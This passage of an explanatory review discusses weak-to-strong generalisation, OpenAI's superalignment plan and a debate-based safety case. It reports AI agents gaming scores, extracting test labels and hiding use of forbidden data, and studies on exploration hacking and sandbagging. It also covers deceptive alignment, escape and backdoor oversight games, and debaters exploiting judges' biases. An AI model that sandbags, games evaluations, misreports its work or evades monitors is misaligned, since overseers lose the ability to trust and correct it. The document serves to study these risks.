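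Both theories assume that pretraining has already brought the student close to what the supervisor wants to teach. Pretraining leakage gives reason to doubt that this assumption will hold for superhuman knowledge. The theorems explain how weak labels could work if a future model represents, for example, a plan's safety in an accessible way, but they aren't evidence that it will.

### Replications and better methods

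EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On four of its 25 datasets, all the models were almost perfect, so there was no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

Attempts to improve on plain training mostly failed. Relabeling the data with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy of the student on the new labels did not consistently help. Neither did removing labels that looked wrong given the student's internal activity. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the overall difference could have been due to chance. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit for models of roughly these sizes.

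EleutherAI suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge about these tasks. Later work found much more room for improvement on at least one other task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two members of the 2023 team, took part in the study. The agents had to train Qwen3-4B to predict which chat replies people preferred, using labels from a model about an eighth of its size.

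Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines this with the strong model's own predictions. It treats the supervisor's labels as evidence about the truth, so training gives the strong model less reward for copying the supervisor's errors.

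The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time. Some agents repeated a training run with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the true labels of test questions by changing one answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the researchers caught and disqualified entries that involved cheating.

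Results on tasks that the agents had not worked on are more informative. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging solutions to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues said this was because the method relies heavily on what the strong model can do without training, and the model was much weaker on code. One of the agents' best methods improved the score of Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, by only 0.5 points, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues attributed this partly to how they had measured the model's own opinions, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

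These failures are relevant to pretraining leakage. Wen and colleagues chose datasets that models could not solve just by remembering pretraining data, so memorised answers alone do not explain the high scores. But the second method worked only where the strong model already had a usable basis for judging, and a superhuman model may lack one on the questions people most need it to answer.

The agents also needed true labels to know which methods worked. Burns and colleagues had the same advantage on a smaller scale. They checked their methods against true labels many times during development, but set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later testing. For superhuman tasks, developers would have to choose a method by testing it on questions they can answer and hope it also works on those they can't. EleutherAI concluded that people would still need a source of labels more reliable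 than ordinary human supervision to check whether a model had learned the right thing.

### How others received the work

Burns and colleagues gave an oral presentation of their results at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, including weak-to-strong work. Researchers disagreed about what the experiments were for. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* describes scalable oversight and weak-to-strong training as two separate ways to deal with unreliable labels. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* raises the possibility that weak-to-strong experiments are better thought of as a model of the problem, on which researchers can test oversight methods.

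The disanalogies matter less if the experiments are a test bed, because researchers can adjust them to resemble the future case more closely, as Burns and colleagues did when they put the weak label in the prompt. But developers who mean to use weak-to-strong training on a superhuman model need to know beforehand that the student won't just copy them. The method was also only one part of a larger superalignment plan, which made further assumptions.

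Another reader questioned the comparison with human supervision. If a person had to choose between two actions by an AI system without understanding either, their labels would be close to random, and a sensible developer would stop collecting them. It might be better to train the system to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, then tell it in plain words what to do on harder ones.

But this alternative also depends on generalisation, because the developer has to hope that a system which follows instructions where people can check will also follow them where they can't. Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes a similar case, in which a model learns what "truth" means from questions people can answer, even if they answer some of them wrongly, and then tells the truth about questions they can't answer. The imitation problem remains, because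 the model might instead learn to say what people believe.

Other readers suggested ways to make a student's understanding of its supervisor useful. One proposed that the student predict both the supervisor's label and the true answer, to learn where they differ. The student could then settle its uncertainties by asking new questions simple enough for the supervisor to answer correctly. Another reader thought that a student might get worse as it became better at predicting its supervisor, then improve again once it understood how far the supervisor wanted it to rely on its own judgement.

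### Human supervisors

Burns and colleagues proposed testing both disanalogies more directly by having third-grade children, aged about eight or nine, supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results resemble those with small models as supervisors. Adults know the answers to questions that children get wrong, so researchers could still calculate the PGR.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The later studies described here all used models as supervisors, which cost much less than people and can label thousands of examples quickly. Imitation saliency therefore remains largely untested in the case that matters most, where the student has learned from human writing and the supervisor makes human mistakes.

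A good result with children would be reassuring but would not prove that weak-to-strong results carry over to superhuman models. Models have probably read far more writing by adults than by eight-year-olds, so they may be worse at predicting children's mistakes than the mistakes of the adults who would supervise a superhuman system. The experiment would also do little to reduce pretraining leakage, because the models would already have read what adults know. But if students copied the children's mistakes, that would be strong evidence that the 2023 gains depended on having another model as supervisor.

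## The assumptions of OpenAI's superalignment plan

OpenAI developed weak-to-strong training for one step of a larger plan. In July 2023 it announced a superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. The team wanted to work out by mid-2027 how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems vastly smarter than people. Burns and colleagues give the plan in four steps:

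1. Once a model is capable enough to automate alignment research, aim to align that model well enough to do the research safely.
2. Align it with the best methods available, such as RLHF, scalable oversight or weak-to-strong training.
3. Check the result with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).
4. Use a large amount of computing power to have the model find ways to align much more capable ones, and continue from there.

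In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and perhaps nobody alive could work it out. Aligning the next model seemed much easier to him. If people could do that, so could an aligned model as capable as those people, and each model could then help align its successor. He wanted to keep the checks in step 3 separate from training, because a model trained to pass a test may learn to pass it without becoming safer.

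### What would show that the plan was failing

Leike gave a timetable in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP. He said the team should know by mid-2025 which techniques would work, leaving mostly engineering, and should have nearly finished the automated researcher by mid-2026. If the team missed its goal, it would tell the public. He added that GPT-4 had not been smart enough to help with alignment research, and if later models weren't either, the problem would be less urgent. So a missed deadline would count against the plan only if models were capable enough and the team still couldn't align them.

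Leike told 80,000 Hours that he worried scalable oversight might not work, or that the team might be measuring the wrong thing or making the wrong research bets. He also worried that automated research might come too late to help. He suggested GPT-5 as a testing ground, because without progress on such models it would be hard to argue that the team was getting closer to its goal. He said people should be more pessimistic if developers couldn't align even current systems, and he took the success of RLHF as grounds for optimism. That success is fairly weak evidence for the plan, since Leike expected RLHF to stop working once people could no longer judge what a model was doing.

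Leike said that one measurable warning sign, a large gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it describes in critiques, would be "very worrying". Saunders and colleagues had already found such a gap on summaries, but Leike did not say how large a gap would be too large. He put the chance that some version of the plan would work at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the team a 15% chance of success, but counted only success within four years.

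Burns and colleagues said their line of work would be falsified if it never proved useful with current models. As a practical milestone, they suggested training GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. By this standard, the method that Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 was disappointing, since it brought no clear gain, but one poor result doesn't show that the work will never be useful.

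OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Leike and Sutskever left the company. This ended the timetable, but it is not evidence for or against the plan's assumptions.

### Base models without hidden goals

Burns and colleagues listed six assumptions behind the plan, in addition to the two disanalogies of their experiments. They thought the assumptions might not hold, and wanted researchers to test them or find ways to make them true. They also warned that alignment plans that look different often depend on closely related assumptions, so the plans may fail together.

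The plan's proponents assumed that a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned, would be very intelligent without having long-term goals. It would therefore not be deceptively aligned (behaving well only to serve a hidden goal). Developers could then use its abilities to build an aligned system, which might have goals of its own.

Leike's argument for this was that pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word (or piece of a word). Filan objected that people write with long-term goals in mind. A scientist may write a paper to advance a research project or a career, and a model that learns to predict such papers might pick up the goals too. Leike replied that models learn simple patterns first in training. Predicting a text by modelling its author's goals and plans and the world's response is very complicated, so he expected a model to learn this late. He agreed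 that researchers should measure it.

To test this assumption, researchers would have to look for lasting goals in the base model itself, because fine-tuning may have caused any deception seen in fine-tuned assistants. This is difficult because a base model continues whatever text it receives, so whether it writes like a liar or an honest person may depend on the prompt.

The assumption may also fail if future models become superhuman mainly through reinforcement learning on long tasks, because there may be no stage at which they are highly capable but have no goals. Burns and colleagues allowed that future methods of building AI might have an equivalent of base models, but did not say what it might be.

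### Concepts that survive optimisation

Suppose weak-to-strong training produces a reward model that recognises honest answers 95% of the time. That may be good enough for checking ordinary answers, but a model trained to score highly will learn to produce more of the dishonest answers that the reward model mistakes for honest ones. Burns and colleagues therefore assumed either that developers can make a learned concept such as honesty robust enough to train against, or that aligning a model will take only a little optimisation.

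They described two ways of using a concept such as honesty or code security. In the best case, developers would turn it into a reward model and train other systems on it. Otherwise, people could ask the superhuman model individual questions and use its answers to look for a better method. Asking individual questions puts much less optimization pressure on the concept, but people could use it far less often.

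Burns and colleagues left the first option for future work. Testing it would require training an assistant against a reward model learned from weak labels, and checking whether the assistant's true quality keeps rising with its reward. Wen and colleagues measured only how accurately their students classified replies, mathematics solutions and code. Among the other experiments described here, DeepMind's debate study provides the closest evidence. In that study, a generator trained against a frozen judge, with no critic, learned to win approval for wrong answers. The judge was an ordinary small model, not trained on weak labels, but there is no obvious reason why weak labels would make a judge harder to fool.

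Burns and colleagues suggested eliciting several related concepts and checking that they give consistent answers. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported some encouraging evidence. When AI agents looked for training methods that did well on one safety benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, but it did when they had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The benchmarks were fixed and the agents trained each model for only about half an hour, so the result does not show what would happen under much heavier optimisation.

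### Concepts the model already has

The plan also needs a superhuman model to have a concept such as honesty that developers can find and use. The model would have to extend the concept to new cases in a way people would approve of if they understood everything the model does.

Leike thought language models made this more likely, because they are trained on so much text about what people value. Filan doubted that the right concept could be in the text, since nobody has written down exactly how a superintelligence should behave. Leike answered that a model doesn't need an exact rule, because it could predict what Filan would think of a given situation. He thought getting a model to act on this knowledge was the harder problem, and compared the danger to a sociopath who knows exactly what people want and decides not to do it.

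His answer covers only part of the assumption, because a model that predicts what Filan would say also predicts his mistakes. The plan needs the model's own view, and Leike acknowledged that it may be hard to tell a model's best belief from the belief of a person it is imitating.

Leike gave two examples of how unevenly training can generalise. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, almost entirely on English, but it also followed instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered a German request in English. ChatGPT was trained to refuse help with crimes, but users could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike said nobody knew why one behaviour carried over and the other didn't. Weak labels may be enough to bring out honesty if it generalises as well as following instructions did, but if it generalises like refusals, a model may be honest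 on the questions people can check and dishonest on others.

### Enough time to use the first capable models

Burns and colleagues assumed that somewhat superhuman models would exist long enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrived. Leike, who co-wrote their paper, had said a few months earlier that a fast takeoff, in which AI improves very rapidly, was "reasonably likely". He compared it to how much game-playing systems such as AlphaGo had improved from week to week.

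He thought automated researchers were the best way to keep up, because they might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work each week. But this helps only if developers have aligned them before the rapid progress begins. He also pointed out that pretraining a new model usually takes months, during which the current one could keep working on alignment. Since far fewer people work on alignment than on making AI more capable, he expected alignment to gain more if both fields automated the same tasks. But it might not if developers used most of their computing power to run automated researchers that make AI more capable.

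80,000 Hours asked Leike whether a model might learn to escape from its developer and do great damage before it could help much with alignment. He was fairly optimistic that useful help would come first, but said developers had to measure both abilities. AI agents have since done useful work on some alignment problems while people still set their tasks and checked their results. This supports his expectation that help would come before superintelligence, but it doesn't show how much time there will be between the two.

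### A gap small enough to bridge

The first models able to automate alignment research might be only moderately superhuman. Burns and colleagues suggested, as an example, that the supervisor and student might differ by at most a factor of 10,000 in effective compute. Their experiments covered gaps of this size and larger, and the results were much better on language tasks than on chess.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, called Houdini. They used the results to rate each model's skill in each role, then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena,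 a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. On that scale, a model rated 400 points above another should win about ten comparisons out of eleven.

They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This closely resembles the last step of OpenAI's plan. Shorter steps make each game easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, for example, the whole chain works only 59% of the time. The table gives the estimates for a total gap of 400 points, using the number of steps with the best odds.

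| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The debate figure is hardly better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. The details are a little more hopeful. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

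Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from the fitted lines without running any chains. Their models had been prompted to deceive, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. The Guards also had to win by observation or argument, whereas a developer can retrain a model or examine its internal activity. There is also no reliable way to convert 400 rating points into a factor of compute. The figures are therefore poor predictions of how OpenAI's plan would go, but they show that dividing a large gap into small steps doesn't make oversight safe by itself.

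Engels and colleagues point out that if losing control once is permanent, the chance of keeping it shrinks each time the process is repeated. With a 10% risk per round, that chance falls below half after seven rounds.

### Leaving human values for later

Burns and colleagues assumed that developers can align an automated researcher well enough to avoid extreme catastrophes without first settling what people should value or how to combine their different values. Leike likewise described the team's task as aligning one AI system with one set of values. He thought it was important to choose those values through a process that people consider fair, but he left that work to others. He warned that even well-aligned systems could lead to a bad future if, for example, they served companies whose interests conflicted with everyone else's.

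This seems more plausible for a system that only does research than for one that governs or runs an economy. People with very different values can agree that a researcher should report its results honestly and not try to escape. But some questions about values would still come up early. If the evidence suggested a 1% chance that the next model had a hidden goal, someone would have to decide whether that was low enough to go ahead.

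### AI agents as alignment researchers

The plan's central idea, that AI can do alignment research, has more direct evidence than any of its assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

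The researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect result each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions as the method's score. Uneven improvement lowers this score, so closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third gives 0.34, while closing half the gap on all three gives 0.5. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities.

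The highest-scoring method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. Starting the agents from a human idea did not help.

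Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to design safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored nearly as well as the released version on the same ten problems. Leike had this kind of practical use in mind when he suggested GPT-5 as a testing ground, although ten benchmarked problems are only part of alignment.

The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues detected this in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work and excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data. In the April study of weak-to-strong training, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge. The researchers could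 recognise these tricks because they knew what a legitimate solution should look like.

In both studies, people chose the problem and the measure of success. Anthropic said it picked weak-to-strong training because the problem was unusually well suited to automation, and that the results did not mean its models were general-purpose alignment scientists. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguished their ten problems from harder ones such as scalable oversight. In 2023, Leike expected other people to automate the running of experiments, and saw his team's job as automating the decisions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve scalable oversight. The agents have made some of these decisions by inventing their own methods, but only where they could use a score to check whether a method worked.

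Anthropic suggested that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use those methods to train agents on tasks that are harder to score, such as planning a research project. But developers would have no true labels for those tasks to check whether the training had worked.

### What critics said about the plan

Filan put a common objection to Leike. An automated researcher would need to be creative, good at planning and knowledgeable about how AI systems go wrong, and a system with all these abilities might already be dangerous. If people could align it, it was unclear what problems would be left for it to solve. Leike replied that the work could consist of small tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, which don't require long-term goals. Training a model this way might make it less capable, but that would matter less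 than it would for a commercial product, because the model only had to be useful to the team. He also said superintelligence would bring further problems, because people would need it to be safe on every kind of task and would want much stronger evidence that it was.

Small tasks make each answer easier to check, but someone still has to decide what all the answers together show. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a plan of this kind could fail at this step even if no model is trying to sabotage it. At each stage, people and AI agents would estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. A convincing but wrong assessment would be more dangerous than a known failure to find a way to align that model, because developers would deploy the model and might rely on it to assess the next one.

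Leike similarly worried more about not knowing how well aligned a system was than about how to improve it, because he thought nobody would want to deploy a system they knew to be dangerous. He imagined a model that was probably safe and would earn a billion dollars a week, while a few experts still had doubts and kept asking for more time.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers. An agent might, for example, reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", a mistake a person would be unlikely to make. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers.

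Developers might discover such errors only after they had deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think agents must do this kind of research reliably the first time, which would require either scalable oversight or predictable generalisation from easier tasks. If so, the plan would need at least one of these methods to work before developers could trust the automated researchers to improve either.

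## The assumptions of the 2025 debate safety case

Before a company relies on a model for alignment research, someone has to show that the model is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what such an argument would need if developers had trained the system by debate. All four, including Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. They did not think anyone could yet make the argument convincingly, and they left some of the evidence blank to show what research was missing.

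The safety case describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model for its own AI research. One copy answers questions from staff and can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs for about 12 hours with unrestricted use of the computers there, then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues worked through the argument only for the second copy, and only for the danger that it sabotages the research, for example by faking data. They left out questions that involve value judgements.

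### From winning debates to safe use

The argument has four main claims, and the system is safe only if all of them hold.

| Claim | Main conditions | Support in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate about as well as it can | Training can find the best strategies, and the debaters don't avoid trying them | Weak theoretical evidence for the first condition, none for the second |
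| A model that debates this well is rarely wrong | Obfuscated arguments don't win, small errors don't change the answer, and human judgements are good enough | A new protocol, prover-estimator debate, and little evidence about human judgements |
| The model stays this accurate in use | Debate and training continue | Simple to argue if the company sets up the training properly |
| The remaining errors can't cause serious harm | Serious harm would take many bad actions | A study of possible attacks, still to be done |

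The second claim is hard to support because nobody can check the model's answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare them with those of an ideal process, which they call M. In M, every argument and counterargument in the tree is written out, and a human judge, or a model imitating one, assesses the end of every branch. Running M would take far too many resources. The developer has to show first that trained debaters give nearly the same answers as M would, and then that M's answers are mostly true. Obfuscated arguments could make the first step fail, because M would expose a flaw that neither debater can find. The second step could fail if an argument uses a word in different senses in different branches, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in the 2020 physics debates. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

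The limit on errors also has to be tight. Let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, T the total number of decisions, and ε′ the fraction of answers that are still wrong after debate training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a full safety case could limit the total harm to an amount proportional to

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from not retraining after every decision, and four times as many decisions only double it. The second grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so even a small error rate becomes the larger problem if the company uses the model for long enough.

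### What changed after 2018

In the 2018 proposal, a model could answer questions without debating once its training was over. In the 2025 scenario, debates continue on every answer and action, and the company keeps retraining the model on the results. This is meant to deal with a model that behaves well in training but differently afterwards. The 2025 safety case also adds to the 2018 list the requirements that debaters explore all their options and that the setting tolerate some mistakes.

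The safety case makes other worries more precise. Irving and colleagues had hoped that nearly optimal debaters would not deliberately mislead the judge. The safety case requires only that such debaters are rarely wrong, and it counts any correct answer as honest. It also turns the doubts about human judges into a limit on their systematic mistakes, because training can teach a model to exploit these, while random mistakes should average out. Buhl and colleagues expected good human judgement to be among the hardest conditions to meet, partly because nobody knows how much systematic error is too much.

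The 2025 safety case leaves out the worry that debate might produce weaker models, because being weaker doesn't make a model less safe. It also doesn't use the 2018 criterion for falsifying debate, which was a judge who keeps changing sides.

### Debaters that hold back

Reinforcement learning can reward only the actions a model tries. If Bob knows a strong counterargument but never uses it, training can't reinforce it, and the debaters may seem to have reached their best play when they haven't. When a model deliberately avoids some actions in training to influence what the model learns, this is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues thought exploration hacking was the main way their first claim could fail, although they called that "mostly a hunch".

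The 2025 debate safety case suggested several possible checks. In one, developers freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the other, Bob, against her. If her score barely falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But this works only if Bob isn't holding back either, which is doubtful when both are copies of one model.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can resist training in this way, and named debate safety cases among the things such resistance could affect. They taught Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to do badly on chosen tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover its ability. Their training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average, so it has nothing to reinforce if every attempt gets the same score.

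How well a model resisted training depended more on its strategy than on how reliably it followed that strategy. On four-option biology questions, one version tried to give wrong answers 95% of the time, but training still raised its accuracy to over 50%. Another version picked the shortest answer 80% of the time, and its accuracy did not rise. Always picking the shortest answer gives the same score on every attempt, whereas a model trying to be wrong sometimes gets a question right by accident. During training, a third version, which could use a search tool, got worse on questions marked as an evaluation and better on the others.

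These models were fairly easy to catch. Another model could identify them from their answers alone, and adding a little random noise to their internal settings briefly improved their performance. Training on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden abilities. Such training may not help much in debate, because there may be no examples of the best arguments to train on. On a programming task, examples from a smaller model were enough to restore the abilities, but the researchers had kept only the examples that performed well.

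Jang and colleagues also gave 12 leading models files describing their supposed training and asked them virology questions. An AI judge classified between 17.9% and 23.3% of the responses as exploration hacking, depending on how much the files explained. Such behaviour was rare when the instructions contained only minimal information, and the researchers concluded that current models don't do it spontaneously. They did not train the models further, so the test shows that models can deliberately hold back, but not that they could continue to do so during training.

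None of the experiments involved debate. Jang and colleagues found that models had more trouble resisting training on tasks with partial credit, because different attempts earned different scores. DeepMind's debate training also gave graded rewards, based on eight votes, so exploration hacking might be harder there, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Judges with systematic blind spots

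In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, outlined an analysis in which debaters exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards them. Voudouris proposed juries as a partial remedy, which help when jurors make fairly unrelated mistakes but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

If three jurors each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. A bias may affect only some questions, so a jury could do better than a single juror on average and still do worse on the questions a dishonest debater would choose.

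A jury of AI judges may be only slightly more accurate than the best single judge, because the best judges can share most of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a test of how well three-member juries decided whether answers were correct, using all ten possible juries drawn from the five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

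Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for such blind spots in people. They had AI models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early claim so that it framed the rest of the debate, using logical fallacies, using professional-sounding jargon, or arguing at great length. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

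The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, while the other people chose it 63% of the time.

This is direct evidence of the kind of systematic error that worried Buhl and colleagues, but it is hard to predict from it how large the effect would be with trained debaters. The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges, which may exaggerate the effect. Only one side used a trick, whereas trained opponents might both learn to, and the effects might partly cancel out. But nobody had trained these debaters to exploit judges, and training might find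 much better tricks.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference may be due to harder stories rather than speaking order.

### Allowing for human error

UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes a way to make debate tolerate some systematic errors. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which ones. The method therefore lets Bob replace the human answers to any 1% of questions with whatever he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument doesn't depend on that 1%. With unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this many errors.

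It is hard to decide which questions the 1% should be measured over. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters ask them strange questions, nearly all from that 1%. Developers can see which questions debaters ask, but they still have to make an assumption about how often people answer them correctly.

A reader also objected that the human judgements that matter to one particular question may be a tiny fraction of all possible judgements, in which case Bob could replace every one of them and Alice would lose even with a good argument. The reader also asked how anyone could measure the error rate without knowing the right answers. A reply suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams, or allowing for as many errors as possible without making the system useless. The second method sets the allowance by what is practical,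 so it doesn't ensure that people's real error rate is below that allowance.

### True statements that mislead

A paper can mislead without making a false claim. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that their final check, which includes questions such as whether the paper contains false claims, might miss such a paper. Debating each step of the research would help somewhat, but individually harmless choices might still add up to a harmful result.

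Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do this honestly while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. Their proofs concern the 2023 protocol for arguments that involve chance, in which one debater, Alice, states the probability of each next result. She can raise or lower every probability slightly, depending on whether the answer to some hidden question is yes or no. If each shift is small enough, she wins about as often as before, but the transcript's information about the hidden answer grows roughly with the number of steps times the square of the shift.

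With the constants in the proof, only shifts below about 0.04 percentage points are guaranteed not to hurt her chances. Shifts that small would take on the order of six million steps to reveal much about the hidden answer. Larger shifts would reveal it faster but make her more likely to lose.

Holland and colleagues proposed letting Bob challenge a consistent drift across many rounds, even if no single probability is far enough off to challenge. This defeats a debater who always shifts the probabilities in one direction. A debater could evade the check by alternating upward and downward shifts in a planned pattern, because the shifts would average out. The researchers note that the check limits only the strategy they studied.

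The result is more limited than the bridge example suggests. It shows that a debater can convey extra information and still win, but not that a judge would notice the information or draw a false conclusion from it. It still exposes a gap in the safety case, because a low error rate does not limit how a model uses its choice among correct answers.

### Whether the setting tolerates mistakes

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a small number of bad decisions can do only a little damage. They thought a secure data centre could qualify, because the model can affect the outside world only through what it sends out, and regular resets make it hard for the model to carry out a long plan. To be cautious, they assumed that every remaining error is as harmful as the model could make it. The developer then has to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the model can get away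 with.

If the model takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions per run on average. But a model with the same average could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth. Retraining during the run would limit this only if the debates caught the bad actions. The final paper also has to pass several debates, which protects against random mistakes by the judge, but a claim that exploits a blind spot in the judge might pass every time.

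The argument also assumes that separate runs can't work together. Buhl and colleagues recognised that a model might interfere with the resets, or that copies might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike.

Even with good isolation, Buhl and colleagues did not expect the most dangerous superhuman systems to qualify as low-stakes, because when a few errors can be disastrous, retraining comes too late. One idea was to have the model propose many possible actions, and to debate and train on these before it takes any of them. They thought this might keep the error rate low in use, but would only partly address the harm from the remaining errors. In the nearer term, they hoped that early systems, used under careful conditions, could do the alignment research needed to make later ones safe.
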